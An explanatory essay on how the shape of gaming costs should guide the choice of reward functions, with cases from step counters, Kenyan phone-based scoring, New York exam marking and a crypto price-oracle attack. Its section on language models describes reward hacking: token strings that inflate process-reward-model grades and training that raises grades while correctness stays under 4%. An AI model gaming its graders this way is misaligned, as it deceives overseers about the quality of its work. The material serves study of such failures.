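# Rewards that are costly to inflate: the convexity of gaming costs as a criterion for choosing reward functions

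## What a gaming cost is and why its shape matters

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error, adjusting it to raise this number. Employers, lenders and examiners apply similar rules to people and firms. The number is usually a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for something harder to observe, such as health, skill or the usefulness of an answer. That underlying quality is the true reward. Gaming means raising the proxy reward without raising the true one. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this reward hacking. Economists connect it with Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control.

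Designers can respond by choosing rewards that are costly to inflate, in particular rewards whose gaming cost is convex, meaning that each further unit of false score costs more than the last. Judging reward functions by this convexity has no settled name. The parts of the idea come from economics, statistics and reinforcement learning, and combining them into one criterion is a synthesis rather than an established result.

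Proxies that nobody can game hardly exist. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies (a policy is a system's rule for acting), including those that choose at random among actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and when two linear functions point in different directions, there is always some direction in which one rises while the other falls. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem and gives a corrected version of a companion theorem, which is that under a mild condition, useful unhackable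 proxies do exist when the system can choose only from a finite list of policies.

The definition is strict, since a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition, proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the policy the designer started from. A proxy can be hackable under the strict definition but not the looser one, depending on how far the gaming goes, and so on what the gaming costs.

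### An everyday example

WeRun, a feature of the Chinese messaging app WeChat, counts users' daily steps and ranks users against their friends. The step count is a proxy for the true reward, exercise. Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap* describes students whose university required 10,000 steps a day. Some shook their phones by hand, and others used a gadget, sold for 20 to 60 yuan (3 to 9 dollars), that swings the phone and adds 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour. Cao's *Running for vanity* mentions a third method, strapping the phone to a pet, and notes that none of these tricks improves the user's health.

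The gaming cost is whatever the scored party gives up to inflate the score by a given amount, which here is effort, money or time. Nobody measured how tiring it is to shake a phone, but the tenth thousand steps are presumably more tiring than the first, so the cost of shaking is plausibly convex. The gadget has a fixed cost because the buyer pays for it once, and then each step takes almost no extra effort or money. It meets the university's target in an hour and a half of swinging, and in about 130 hours it would produce the 850,000 steps that earned one of the trees requiring more steps in a desert-planting scheme run by the payments company Ant Financial. A WeChat spokeswoman said the company could close the accounts of cheats but had not yet closed any, so the risk of punishment added little to the gaming cost.

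When the gadget came on the market, the cost of gaming the step count changed shape, even though the measure itself stayed the same. A cost curve describes the cheapest method known at the time, so a designer's measurements don't cover methods found later.

### Three shapes of cost

Suppose the reward is b per unit of score, and inflating the score by m units costs the scored party c(m). The party gains bm − c(m) from gaming and picks the m that maximizes this gain.

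Suppose that inflating the measure by m units costs the party c(m) = m², and that each unit earns it b. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one further unit, is 2m. The party keeps inflating until the marginal cost equals b, which happens at m = b/2. The amount of inflation therefore rises in proportion to b, with no sudden jumps.

Now let c(m) = 3m, so that every unit costs 3. The party does no gaming if b is below 3, but if b is above 3, every unit gains more than it costs and the party inflates the score as far as it can. Raising b from 2.9 to 3.1 therefore takes the score from no inflation to the maximum, so a small error about the cost matters far more here than under the quadratic.

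For the gadget's case, take a fixed cost of 5, no cost per unit after that, and a physical limit of 10 units. At b = 4, the party inflates by the full 10 units and gains 40 − 5 = 35. A cap on the reward prevents gaming only if it is below 1.25 units, where the reward equals the fixed cost. With a cap of 3 units, the party still gains 12 − 5 = 7, so it inflates less but doesn't stop. With a cap of 1 unit, it would lose 1, so it doesn't inflate at all. In practice, a designer who cannot tell false score from true must cap the reward for both. Concave costs, whose marginal cost falls as inflation grows, also push towards extremes, because a party that gains by starting to inflate gains more by continuing.

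Audits often add a fixed cost to gaming, which can deter someone from starting but doesn't affect how far they go once gaming is worthwhile. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model an applicant who must gain one unit of score to be accepted, where the chance of detection depends on which item the applicant fakes and not on how much. Earning a credential costs 0.6, and overstating one's assets costs 0.2. Getting caught costs 2, which includes the lost acceptance and a penalty. With a detection rate of 5%, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

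Convex costs also make gaming predictable enough to correct. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a statistician who publishes a prediction formula to people who can then manipulate their data. If manipulating an item by an amount a costs (c/k)·aᵏ, with k above 1, and the formula gives the item a positive weight w, each person inflates it by (w/c)^(1/(k−1)). This equals w/c for quadratic costs (k = 2), and when c = 1 it approaches one unit as k grows, whatever the weight. A statistician who knows the costs can compute the inflation in advance and subtract it, which restores the accuracy of the predictions. People still manipulate their data, because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are, and their effort is wasted. Researchers estimated quadratic costs from behaviour in a field experiment on phone-based scores in Kenya.

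The correction relies on everyone facing the same costs. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) consider two groups, one of which can manipulate at lower cost. For example, wealthier applicants can pay for coaching in test-taking tricks. Even a decision-maker who knows both groups' costs admits some unqualified members of the lower-cost group and rejects some qualified members of the higher-cost group.

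One weakness of convex costs is that small amounts of inflation cost almost nothing. With c(m) = m², any positive pay per unit produces some gaming, whereas a linear cost of 3 per unit stops it completely when pay is below 3 per unit. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) analysed contracts that depend on an outcome one party can falsify at a cost. For a broad class of cost functions, the best contract that leaves no reason to lie is flat over a low range of outcomes and then rises with a slope below one. *Insurance Claims Fraud* (Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner, 2021) traces later work on inflated insurance claims back to this model. According to *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021), Crocker and Slemrod found that preventing all manipulation becomes prohibitively expensive when small lies cost little.

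The other weakness is that when a score has many items, a steep cost of inflating each one doesn't ensure a steep cost of inflating the total. If inflating each of n items costs the square of the amount, spreading a total inflation M evenly over them costs M²/n, which falls as n grows. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a version of this for audits in which the chance of detection rises with the square of the amount faked. In their formula, a fake that would have a 40% chance of detection in one item has a 19% chance overall when the applicant splits it equally between two.

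### Gaming compared with real improvement

Real improvement usually gets more expensive as the score rises, too. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a $7,703 campaign that used AI systems to raise a leaderboard score in computational biology. The first 56% of the gain cost about $170 per hundredth of a point, and the rest cost $1,080 per hundredth, more than six times as much. If gaming the score had also become six times as expensive over the same range, the rising cost would not have favoured honest work.

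So convexity is not enough. As the stakes rise, gaming must become dearer faster than real improvement does. Suppose that e units of real improvement cost e², that m units of gaming cost m⁴, and that the reward pays b for a unit of either. The party pushes each activity until its marginal cost equals b, which means 2e = b and 4m³ = b. At b = 4 this gives two units of real improvement and one of gaming, so a third of the gain is false. At b = 32 it gives sixteen and two, and the false share is a ninth. Other pairs of costs, all of them convex, behave differently:

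| Cost of real improvement | Cost of gaming | False share at b = 4 | False share at b = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e² | m⁴ | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| e² | m² | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| e⁴ | m² | 2/3 | 8/9 |

Suppose the amounts of gaming and real improvement the party has chosen each rose by 1%. A small increase in pay lowers the false share exactly when the marginal cost of gaming would rise by a larger percentage than the marginal cost of real improvement. With a gaming cost of m⁴ and an improvement cost of e², the marginal costs rise by about 3% and 1%. If both costs are quadratic, the two percentages are equal, and the false share stays the same however much the designer pays.

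Even where the condition holds, the amount of gaming can still grow. In the first row, it doubles from one unit to two as pay rises from 4 to 32. Where a single unit of false score can do serious harm, gaming's share of the score is the wrong measure. The advantage also reverses when pay is low. At b = 0.5, the same party makes a quarter of a unit of real improvement and half a unit of false improvement, because m⁴ is nearly flat close to zero.

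Steepening both costs together does not help much either. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider faking and improving costs that have the same power a and differ only in their unit costs. The ratio of false to real gain is then the unit cost of improving divided by that of faking, raised to the power 1/(a − 1). In a quadratic example where improving has three times the unit cost of faking, an applicant who is 0.6 short of the bar fakes 0.45 and gains the other 0.15 by improving. As long as faking has the lower unit cost, the faked share approaches 100% as a falls toward 1 and the costs become linear. As a grows, the split approaches even, but real improvement never makes up more than half of the gain.

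The level of the gaming cost matters as well as its shape. In the simulations of *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), people face a series of thresholds for promotion, and real improvement costs 1 per unit. When gaming costs less than 0.28 per unit, no sequence of thresholds can get people to improve at all.

### Flattening the reward

A designer who cannot change the cost of gaming can change how the score is converted into reward. Suppose the reward is the square root of the score, so a reward of 2 requires a score of 4 and a reward of 3 requires a score of 9. If each unit of inflation costs 3, earning r units of reward by gaming costs 3r². The cost is still linear in the score, but it is now quadratic in the reward. With a linear cost of score, any concave reward, meaning one that increases less with each further unit of score, makes each further unit of reward cost more to game.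 This is because the marginal cost of reward is the marginal cost of score divided by the slope of the reward, and the slope keeps falling. Sigmoid rewards, which level off towards a ceiling, work on this principle.

The same conversion applies to honest work. If honestly raising the score by e units costs e², earning r units of reward that way now costs r⁴. Flattening therefore raises the cost per unit of reward by the same factor for gaming and honest work at any given score, and it affects the scored party just as cutting b would.

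A flatter reward can then raise or lower the false share, depending on the two cost curves. In the first row of the table, where gaming has the steeper cost, suppose the reward is flattened until the last unit of score earns 4 instead of 32. Gaming falls from two units to one, but real improvement falls from sixteen units to two, so the false share rises from a ninth to a third. In the last row, where gaming has the gentler cost, the same change lowers the false share from eight ninths to two thirds. Flattening the reward therefore helps where gaming costs rise too slowly, but where they already rise fast, it gives up a lot of real improvement to prevent a little gaming.

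### What a model pays

A language model in training doesn't spend money or get tired, so the cost of gaming has to be measured in other units. The model's score often comes from a reward model, which developers train on human or AI preferences to grade answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares three ways to exploit a reward model's errors: through changes to the language model's weights, through selection among its answers, and through prompts. The natural units of cost are training steps for changes to the weights, the number of answers drawn for selection, and words of text for prompts. Effort can also be treated as a limited budget. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) does this by adapting Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 theory of employment contracts. In its model, computation used for qualities the evaluation covers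 is unavailable for those it misses.

Gaming costs need not be convex. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested process reward models, which grade each step of a piece of reasoning, by searching for strings of tokens (words or fragments of words) that would raise the grades of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. On problems not used in the search, the smallest of the three graders gave these solutions an average grade of 0.305. Adding 50 tokens raised that average by 0.224, and adding 100 raised it by 0.619. The second 50 tokens raised the grade more than the first 50, so the cost in tokens was concave over this range. The two larger graders were harder to inflate, and the grade from one of them fell under attack.

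The same researchers also trained a model on the grades alone and attributed 43% of the gain in reward to changes in style. The share of the gain that did not reflect better mathematics was probably higher, because the grades rose above 0.9 while the share of correct answers stayed below 4%.

Developers can also impose a cost by keeping the starting model as a reference policy and subtracting from the reward a penalty for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, averaged over the answers the new model gives. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) define the training objective as expected reward minus the KL divergence divided by β, where a larger β means stronger pressure on the score. The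 best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e raised to β times its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one.

They apply this to a grader that is right about typical answers but overrates a few rare bad ones. Suppose the bad answers make up one in a thousand under the reference policy and the grader scores them one point too high. At β = 7, the formula multiplies their odds by about 1,100, making them slightly more than half of all answers. The gaming cost of giving only bad answers would be 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000. That cost depends on how rare the bad answers are under the reference policy, and it is the same whether the grader overrates them by one point or fifty.

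The student can compare the gadget's full price with the full gain before buying it, but training algorithms mostly take small steps that raise the reward immediately, so they may miss a loophole that raises the reward only after first lowering it. A fixed cost could therefore be more effective against an algorithm than against a person, though perhaps only for a time. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

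## Phone-based scores in Kenya: measuring what it costs people to fake behaviour

A designer has to measure a cost curve before using it. One way is to pay people at different rates for the same action and record how much more of it they do. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment that did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that compute a credit score from how applicants use their phones. Around the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster reportedly spent several months working out a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards and then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what their phone use suggested about them, for instance that they had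 a high income.

Participants installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 measures of calls, texts, app use, battery level and location. Each Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, and participants saw its terms only after accepting it. Every week the researchers gave about a third of participants a control challenge, which paid a flat amount whatever they did with their phones. The others got a simple challenge that paid for one action, for example 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent after 6 pm.

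For each behaviour, the researchers set a base rate of pay per action and multiplied it by −2, −1, 1, 2, 4 or 8, drawn at random. When the rate was negative, they deducted money for each action from a larger starting amount. They capped the weekly payment at 250 shillings at first and at 1,000 from late October 2019. Because the draw was random, heavy texters were no more likely than others to get a high rate for texts, so differences in texting between the rates reflect the pay rather than who received it.

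This stage took 19 weeks. Over the next eight weeks, the challenges resembled a real scoring system. A participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, say, that they were a high earner. Some participants saw the scoring formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour, while others knew only what the app was trying to guess.

### From payments to costs

The payment rule is linear. Each person receives α + β′x, where α is a fixed amount, x lists the person's behaviours over the week, and β lists the pay per unit of each behaviour. Each person also has a natural level of each behaviour, listed in x₀, which they would choose if it had no effect on their pay. Moving from x₀ to x costs them ½(x − x₀)′C(x − x₀). Each diagonal entry of C sets how steeply the cost of changing one behaviour rises, and the off-diagonal entries set how much changing one behaviour makes another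 easier or harder to change.

A person changes each behaviour until its marginal cost equals the pay for one more unit, so β = C(x − x₀) and therefore x = x₀ + C⁻¹β. With a single behaviour, the person inflates it by b/c, the pay per unit divided by the cost parameter. This is the quadratic case of Hennessy and Goodhart's formula.

Solving the same equation for c gives the cost. If paying people 1 cent per text leads them to send 29 extra texts a week, c is 1/29, or about 0.035. The 29th extra text then costs the sender 1 cent in money and trouble, and the tenth costs about a third of a cent.

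Björkegren and colleagues estimated each person's natural behaviour from the control weeks, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same week. They then chose the costs, C, that best explained behaviour in the paid weeks, so that the unexplained part was unrelated to the rate of pay. To allow for differences between people, they divided each person's costs by an estimate of their gaming ability. People who described their technical skills as advanced found faking 9% easier than others. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

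They set the off-diagonal entries of C to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate them. But some behaviours clearly affect others. Paying people for missed incoming calls also raised the number of texts they sent, perhaps because they were asking friends to ring them. Other behaviours overlap by definition, since an evening text is also a text. With the off-diagonal entries at zero, the model includes a separate cost for inflating each count, even though one message raises both.

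### Cheap texts and expensive averages

The 2026 appendix to the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction: Online Appendix*, lists estimated costs for 64 behaviours. The table shows some of them, with the weekly change the model predicts when people are paid 1 cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated c, in cents per unit squared | Predicted change at 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
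| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | 0.00005 |
| Average length of all calls, in seconds | 3.1 million | 0.0000003 |

The order of the lowest costs is plausible, since texts cost less than calls, and people can make a call more easily than they can get someone to call them. The highest cost is for the share of time spent within half a kilometre of the research centre, at 184 billion per percentage point squared, about five trillion times the figure for texts.

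The larger cost estimates reveal little about how hard the behaviour is to fake. Some are large because of the choice of unit. Using Gmail at all during the week has an estimated cost of 10,350, although opening an app takes seconds. The measure is yes or no, so it can rise by at most one, and if a payment of 100 cents persuaded one more person in ten, the estimated cost would be 100/0.1 = 1,000. The estimation method also pushes costs towards infinity unless the data show a response. A cost in the millions therefore means that the researchers detected almost no response at the rates they offered.

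The high estimates were also unstable. The researchers used preliminary cost estimates for the later challenges and revised them after the experiment. The estimated cost of texts sent stayed at 0.035, but the estimate for lengthening the average evening call rose from 19 to 19,761, and the estimate for lengthening the average call rose from 741 to 3.1 million. The experiment gives a good idea of which behaviours are easy to fake, but not of how much harder the others are.

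### Putting less weight on what people can fake

Some people game more than others, so a designer cannot subtract all of the inflation, and what remains obscures the differences the score should measure. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who cares only about accurate decisions. When decisions respond more strongly to the data, people manipulate the data more, which makes it less informative. A designer who can commit to a rule in advance therefore does better by giving the data less weight than a statistician looking at the resulting behaviour would recommend.

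Suppose, for example, that a trait has variance 1 across people and that behaviour would match it exactly if nobody gamed. With weight β on the behaviour, each person inflates it by β times their gaming ability, which also has variance 1 and is unrelated to the trait. The score multiplies this inflation by β again, so the false part of the score is β² times ability. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the true part and quadruples the false part. After the designer subtracts the average inflation, the mean squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

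A designer who fits the rule to ungamed data chooses a weight of β = 1. The error is then 1, the same as if everyone had been given the average score. Repeatedly refitting the rule to the latest gamed data leads to a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. A designer who allows from the start for how people will respond chooses 0.59, and the error falls to 0.29. At 0.68 the weight already fits the existing behaviour as well as possible, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, and the resulting drop in gaming reduces the error by more.

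Repeated refitting doesn't always lead to a stable rule. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, faking cost half of the population ten times as much as the other half. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on ungamed data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Repeated refitting swung between very different rules, and the error was still above 1,000 after 1,000 rounds. The rule designed to account for gaming had an error of about 7.

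Leaving out every behaviour that is easy to fake discards information, though it would be simpler. The average battery level of a phone, for instance, was easy to change but was among the better predictors of the traits in the study. In the researchers' simulations, reducing the weights of easily faked behaviours worked better than dropping them. Increasing a behaviour's weight can also make sense if the people who find it easy to fake are mostly the people the designer is looking for, because faking it then helps to identify them.

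### The income rule and the cost of publishing it

For each trait, the researchers compared a standard rule with an adjusted one. They fitted the standard rule to ungamed behaviour using LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. For the adjusted rule they used the estimated costs to choose the weights that would predict best after people had responded. Both kinds of rule used at most three behaviours, so that participants could read them on a small screen. The rules for income paid the following amounts, in cents:

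| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 301 | 305 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0 | −0.121 |
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The adjusted rule cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters, but cuts the weight on calls, which are harder to fake, by only 13%. Under the standard rule, the formula b/c predicts that a typical participant who knows the weights will send 11 fewer texts and make 1.3 more calls. Participants who saw the standard rule sent about 17 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls than in control weeks. The standard errors were 11 texts and 13 calls, so the changes are consistent with both the prediction and no response.

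The next table gives the errors in dollars. Each error is the root mean squared difference between what a rule paid people and what they should have received given their actual income or other trait.

| | Income, standard | Income, adjusted | All traits, standard | All traits, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in control weeks | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Model's forecast for a published rule | 3.70 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 4.02 |
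| Actual error, rule kept secret | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, rule published | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

For income alone, the adjusted rule's advantage of 19 cents after publication could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50), since it comes from only 164 participant-weeks. Phone use also predicted income poorly, explaining under 3% of its variation. Across all traits, the advantage was 51 cents, which is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

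Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When the adjusted rule was published, its error was 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's and 11% higher than the secret adjusted rule's. In the July 2023 version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, the increases were 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the adjusted one. The newer results include weeks that the main 2023 analysis left out, which may explain the change. In both versions, the adjustment removes more than half of the increase in error.

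These losses are probably larger than they would be under a typical scoring rule, because the researchers favoured testing traits for which the two methods gave clearly different rules. They acknowledge in the 2026 appendix that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation.

The model was better at ranking the rules than at forecasting their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rules, far above the actual $4.64. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the method seems to work by avoiding weights that encourage heavy gaming, so precise cost estimates may not be essential.

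Secrecy protected the rules partly because people had to guess which behaviour was rewarded. Across all the traits, participants who had seen the formula changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction in 75.4% of the comparisons, against 38.5% for those who hadn't. Many of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Was convexity tested or assumed?

The cost estimates assume convexity, because the model gives every behaviour a quadratic cost. The 2023 version states this assumption explicitly. The random rates of pay can be used to check it afterwards, since different cost curves imply different responses to the same increase in pay. Hennessy and Goodhart's formula implies that if cost is proportional to mᵏ, inflation is proportional to b^(1/(k − 1)). The table shows the inflation expected at the higher rates, as a multiple of the inflation at the base rate.

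| Cost curve | 2 × base rate | 4 × base rate | 8 × base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| m^1.5 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| m² | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| m³ | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |

In the 2026 appendix, the researchers checked whether costs are quadratic by pooling 179,475 observations across behaviours, putting pay and behaviour on common scales, and plotting one against the other. The smoothed curve is close to a straight line, as quadratic costs imply, and they call the quadratic a reasonable if imperfect approximation. They judged this from the plot and did not formally test the quadratic against other powers.

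The plot also shows a weaker response to deductions than to rewards, although few participants faced deductions. This matters for the income rule, which works largely by deducting money for texts. The model assumes that sending ten fewer texts is as hard as sending ten more. If sending fewer is harder, the researchers overestimated how much people would game that part of the rule.

Average behaviour can rise in a straight line with pay even if nobody's costs are convex. Suppose each person can add up to 100 texts a week at a constant cost per text, and these costs are spread evenly across people from 0 to 10 cents. If each added text earns 2 cents, a fifth of the people add 100 texts and the rest add none, for an average of 20. At 4 cents, the average is 40. To find out whether each person's costs are convex, researchers would have to follow the same people at several rates of pay for the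 same behaviour.

The difference is unimportant for predicting the average response, but it affects the accuracy of individual scores, because in the second case a few people fake as much as they can while the others remain honest, and the score tells them apart poorly.

The cap on payments also complicates the check. The researchers chose the base rates so that, at the highest multiple, a person at the 90th percentile of ordinary behaviour would reach the cap without faking anything. Nobody had a reason to go beyond the cap, which would reduce the response at high pay. Because the formula for behaviour has no term for the cap, this would make costs look more convex than they are.

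Finally, the experiment covers only small stakes, at most about $10 a week. One respondent to a later survey about the experiment pointed out that somebody paid by the second for calls could ring a friend and leave the line open all day. The 2023 version mentions that a service could send messages automatically. Either method would make each further unit almost free, as the step-counting gadget did, and would become more attractive as the stakes rose.

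### Replacing the experiment with a survey

An experiment of this kind is slow and expensive, so the researchers also asked 13 experts and 158 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to guess the results. In a typical question, they told respondents that people send 55 texts in an ordinary week and asked how many those people would send if they earned 2 cents per text. The researchers then used the answers to work out the cost of faking each behaviour, as they had with the results of the experiment.

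The costs from the survey and the experiment had a correlation of only 0.30. The survey also greatly understated how much the costs differed between behaviours. Among the seven behaviours that appear in the rules for income and intelligence, the highest cost was about one and a half times the lowest in the survey, but about a hundred times the lowest in the experiment.

The calculation may be part of the problem. The researchers divided the pay by the change each respondent predicted, using 0.001 for anyone who predicted no change, and averaged the results. With pay of $0.02, a prediction of ten extra texts enters the average as 0.002 and a prediction of no change enters as 20. The average therefore depends mostly on how many respondents predicted no change, and hardly at all on how large a change the others predicted.

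Even so, the survey costs were useful for income, one of the two traits the researchers tried. In simulations based on the experimental costs, the standard income rule had an error of $3.88 once published. Adjusting the rule with the survey costs reduced the error to $3.64, about four fifths of the improvement from adjusting it with the experimental costs, which reduced the error to $3.59. For intelligence, the survey costs made no real difference, and the experimental costs reduced the error by only about a cent.

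### Reading costs from a pass mark

A designer who has only records of past scores can still detect gaming if the reward jumps at a threshold. Without gaming, the number of people at each score should follow a smooth curve. Gaming moves people from just below the threshold to just above it, which leaves a dip below and a spike above. Economists call this bunching, and they have used it to study how taxpayers adjust their reported income where tax rates change.

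Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, applied the idea to the Regents exams, which high-school students in New York take in order to graduate. On a scale of 0 to 100, a score of 55 in five core subjects once earned the lowest diploma, and 65 earns a more prestigious one. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. They had to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if the score was between 60 and 64, and principals could order the same for scores from 50 to 54.

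The study covers 1.6 million core exams that about 515,000 students in New York City took between 2004 and 2010. To estimate how many papers would have scored near the two thresholds without gaming, the researchers left out the scores around them and fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the number of papers at each remaining score. They compared these estimates with the actual numbers, averaging the shortfall below each threshold and the excess at or just above it. The shortfall and excess were about the same size, as one would expect if teachers had lifted papers over the threshold.

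Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers raised about 6% of all core exams over a threshold. Among exams close enough to the threshold to be raised over it, the share was 44%. Across schools, this share ranged from 24% at the 10th percentile to almost 60% at the 90th. Pressure on schools to raise their results did not explain the pattern. The researchers think that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing.

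Having a score lifted as a favour raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. Some students who passed this way probably missed the chance to learn the basic material properly.

Two reforms show how strongly the gaming depended on opportunity. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers just below the threshold, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools began marking the papers at central sites, and manipulation disappeared. The second reform made it harder to favour a particular student but also removed much of the reason to, so the added difficulty can't be the only explanation for the fall.

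The researchers assumed that teachers raised scores by up to five points, from as low as 50 or 60. They took this limit from the re-marking rules rather than estimating it from the dip. They did not model what a teacher gives up by inflating a mark, although they mention that it could explain why some teachers did it more than others. They found less manipulation in mathematics and science, where multiple-choice questions count for more. Teachers may have thought it was worse to change those answers than to mark an essay generously, but the researchers lacked the data to test this.

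The marking scheme gives some evidence about the shape of the cost. In English and social studies, one extra mark on an essay typically added four points to the final score, so a teacher could lift a paper from 61 to 65, or from 64 to 68, with a single mark. Over that short range, raising a score by four points cost the teacher no more than raising it by one, which is closer to a fixed cost than to a convex one.

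A threshold also provides little evidence about convexity. A teacher gains the same pass by lifting a 60 as by lifting a 64. If c(m) is the cost of adding m points, the teacher adds them whenever c(m) is less than the value they place on the pass. Suppose this value is spread evenly across teachers from 0 to 10. With a linear cost of m, 90% of teachers would add one point if that was enough to pass, 80% would add two and 70% would add three. With a cost of m², the shares would be 90%, 60% and 10%. But a linear cost would also produce the second set of shares if fewer teachers placed a high value on a pass. We cannot separate the cost of lifting a score from the wish to lift it using the dip alone, whereas the experimenters in Nairobi set the reward themselves.

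Bunching also does not reveal any gaming spread evenly over the scale. If teachers had added two points to every paper, the whole distribution would have moved up and stayed smooth, and there would have been no bunching to detect.

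## Price benchmarks: how the shape of the cost decides between a mean and a median

The researchers in Kenya used the cost of faking each behaviour to decide how much weight to give it. Some scores instead combine several readings of the same thing, such as the price of a token on several exchanges. The designer can combine them with a mean, a median or another method, and the best choice depends on whether distorting a reading has a fixed cost or one that rises with the size of the distortion.

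A price benchmark summarises the prices in a market at a given time. The 4pm Fix, for example, gives daily exchange rates based on trades made around 4 pm in London. Payments on many loans and derivatives depend on benchmarks, so somebody with a large enough contract can profit from moving the benchmark, even if the trades that move it lose money. In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain carry out contracts automatically, these benchmarks are called price oracles. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026) cites an estimate that decentralised finance platforms lost $403 million to oracle manipulation in 2022.

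### The Mango Markets case

Mango Markets was a trading platform that let users borrow against the value of their holdings. It valued its own token, MNGO, at the average price on three exchanges. In October 2022 a trader drained the platform. The US derivatives and securities regulators both sued, in the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) and the SEC's *Complaint* (2023).

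According to the complaints, the trader put about $5 million into each of two anonymous accounts. One account then sold contracts on 488 million MNGO to the other at about 4 cents per token. If the price rose, the buying account would gain, and the selling account could lose no more than its deposit. The trader then spent about 20 minutes buying MNGO on the three exchanges, and its price rose to 13 cents on one, 45 cents on another and 91 cents on the third. On paper, the buying account's contracts were now worth over $200 million. The trader used them as collateral to borrow about $116 million of other assets, which he withdrew.

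The trader's two deposits totaled $10 million, which Hernando-Veciana describes as the amount used to manipulate the oracle. The purchases that moved the prices cost less. The SEC counts about 4.5 million purchased tokens, which would have cost about $4 million even at the peak price. The CFTC says the trader spent just over $75,000 on the exchange where the price reached 45 cents. The contracts covered about a hundred times as many tokens as the trader bought, so small trades in a thin market set the value of a much larger position.

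The average of 13, 45 and 91 cents is about 50 cents, and the median is 45 cents, so using the median would have made little difference once all three prices had moved. But if the trader had moved only the price on the third exchange, the average would still have risen to 33 cents, while the median would have stayed at 4 cents.

### The cheapest way to move a benchmark

Hernando-Veciana asks which benchmark is the most expensive to move by a given amount. In the model, distorting a price by q costs c(q), which rises with q, plus a fixed cost F. On a blockchain, F is mainly what the manipulator pays to have a transaction processed at the right moment. The manipulator chooses the cheapest set of distortions that moves the benchmark by the given amount, and the designer wants to maximize that minimum cost.

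Suppose five prices all equal 100, and a trader wants to raise the benchmark to 101. Let the cost of distorting a price by q be kq². To raise the mean by 1, the distortions must add up to 5. Raising a single price by 5 would cost 25k, but raising all five by 1 costs only 5k. To raise the median by 1, the trader needs to raise only three prices by 1, which costs 3k, so the mean is harder to move.

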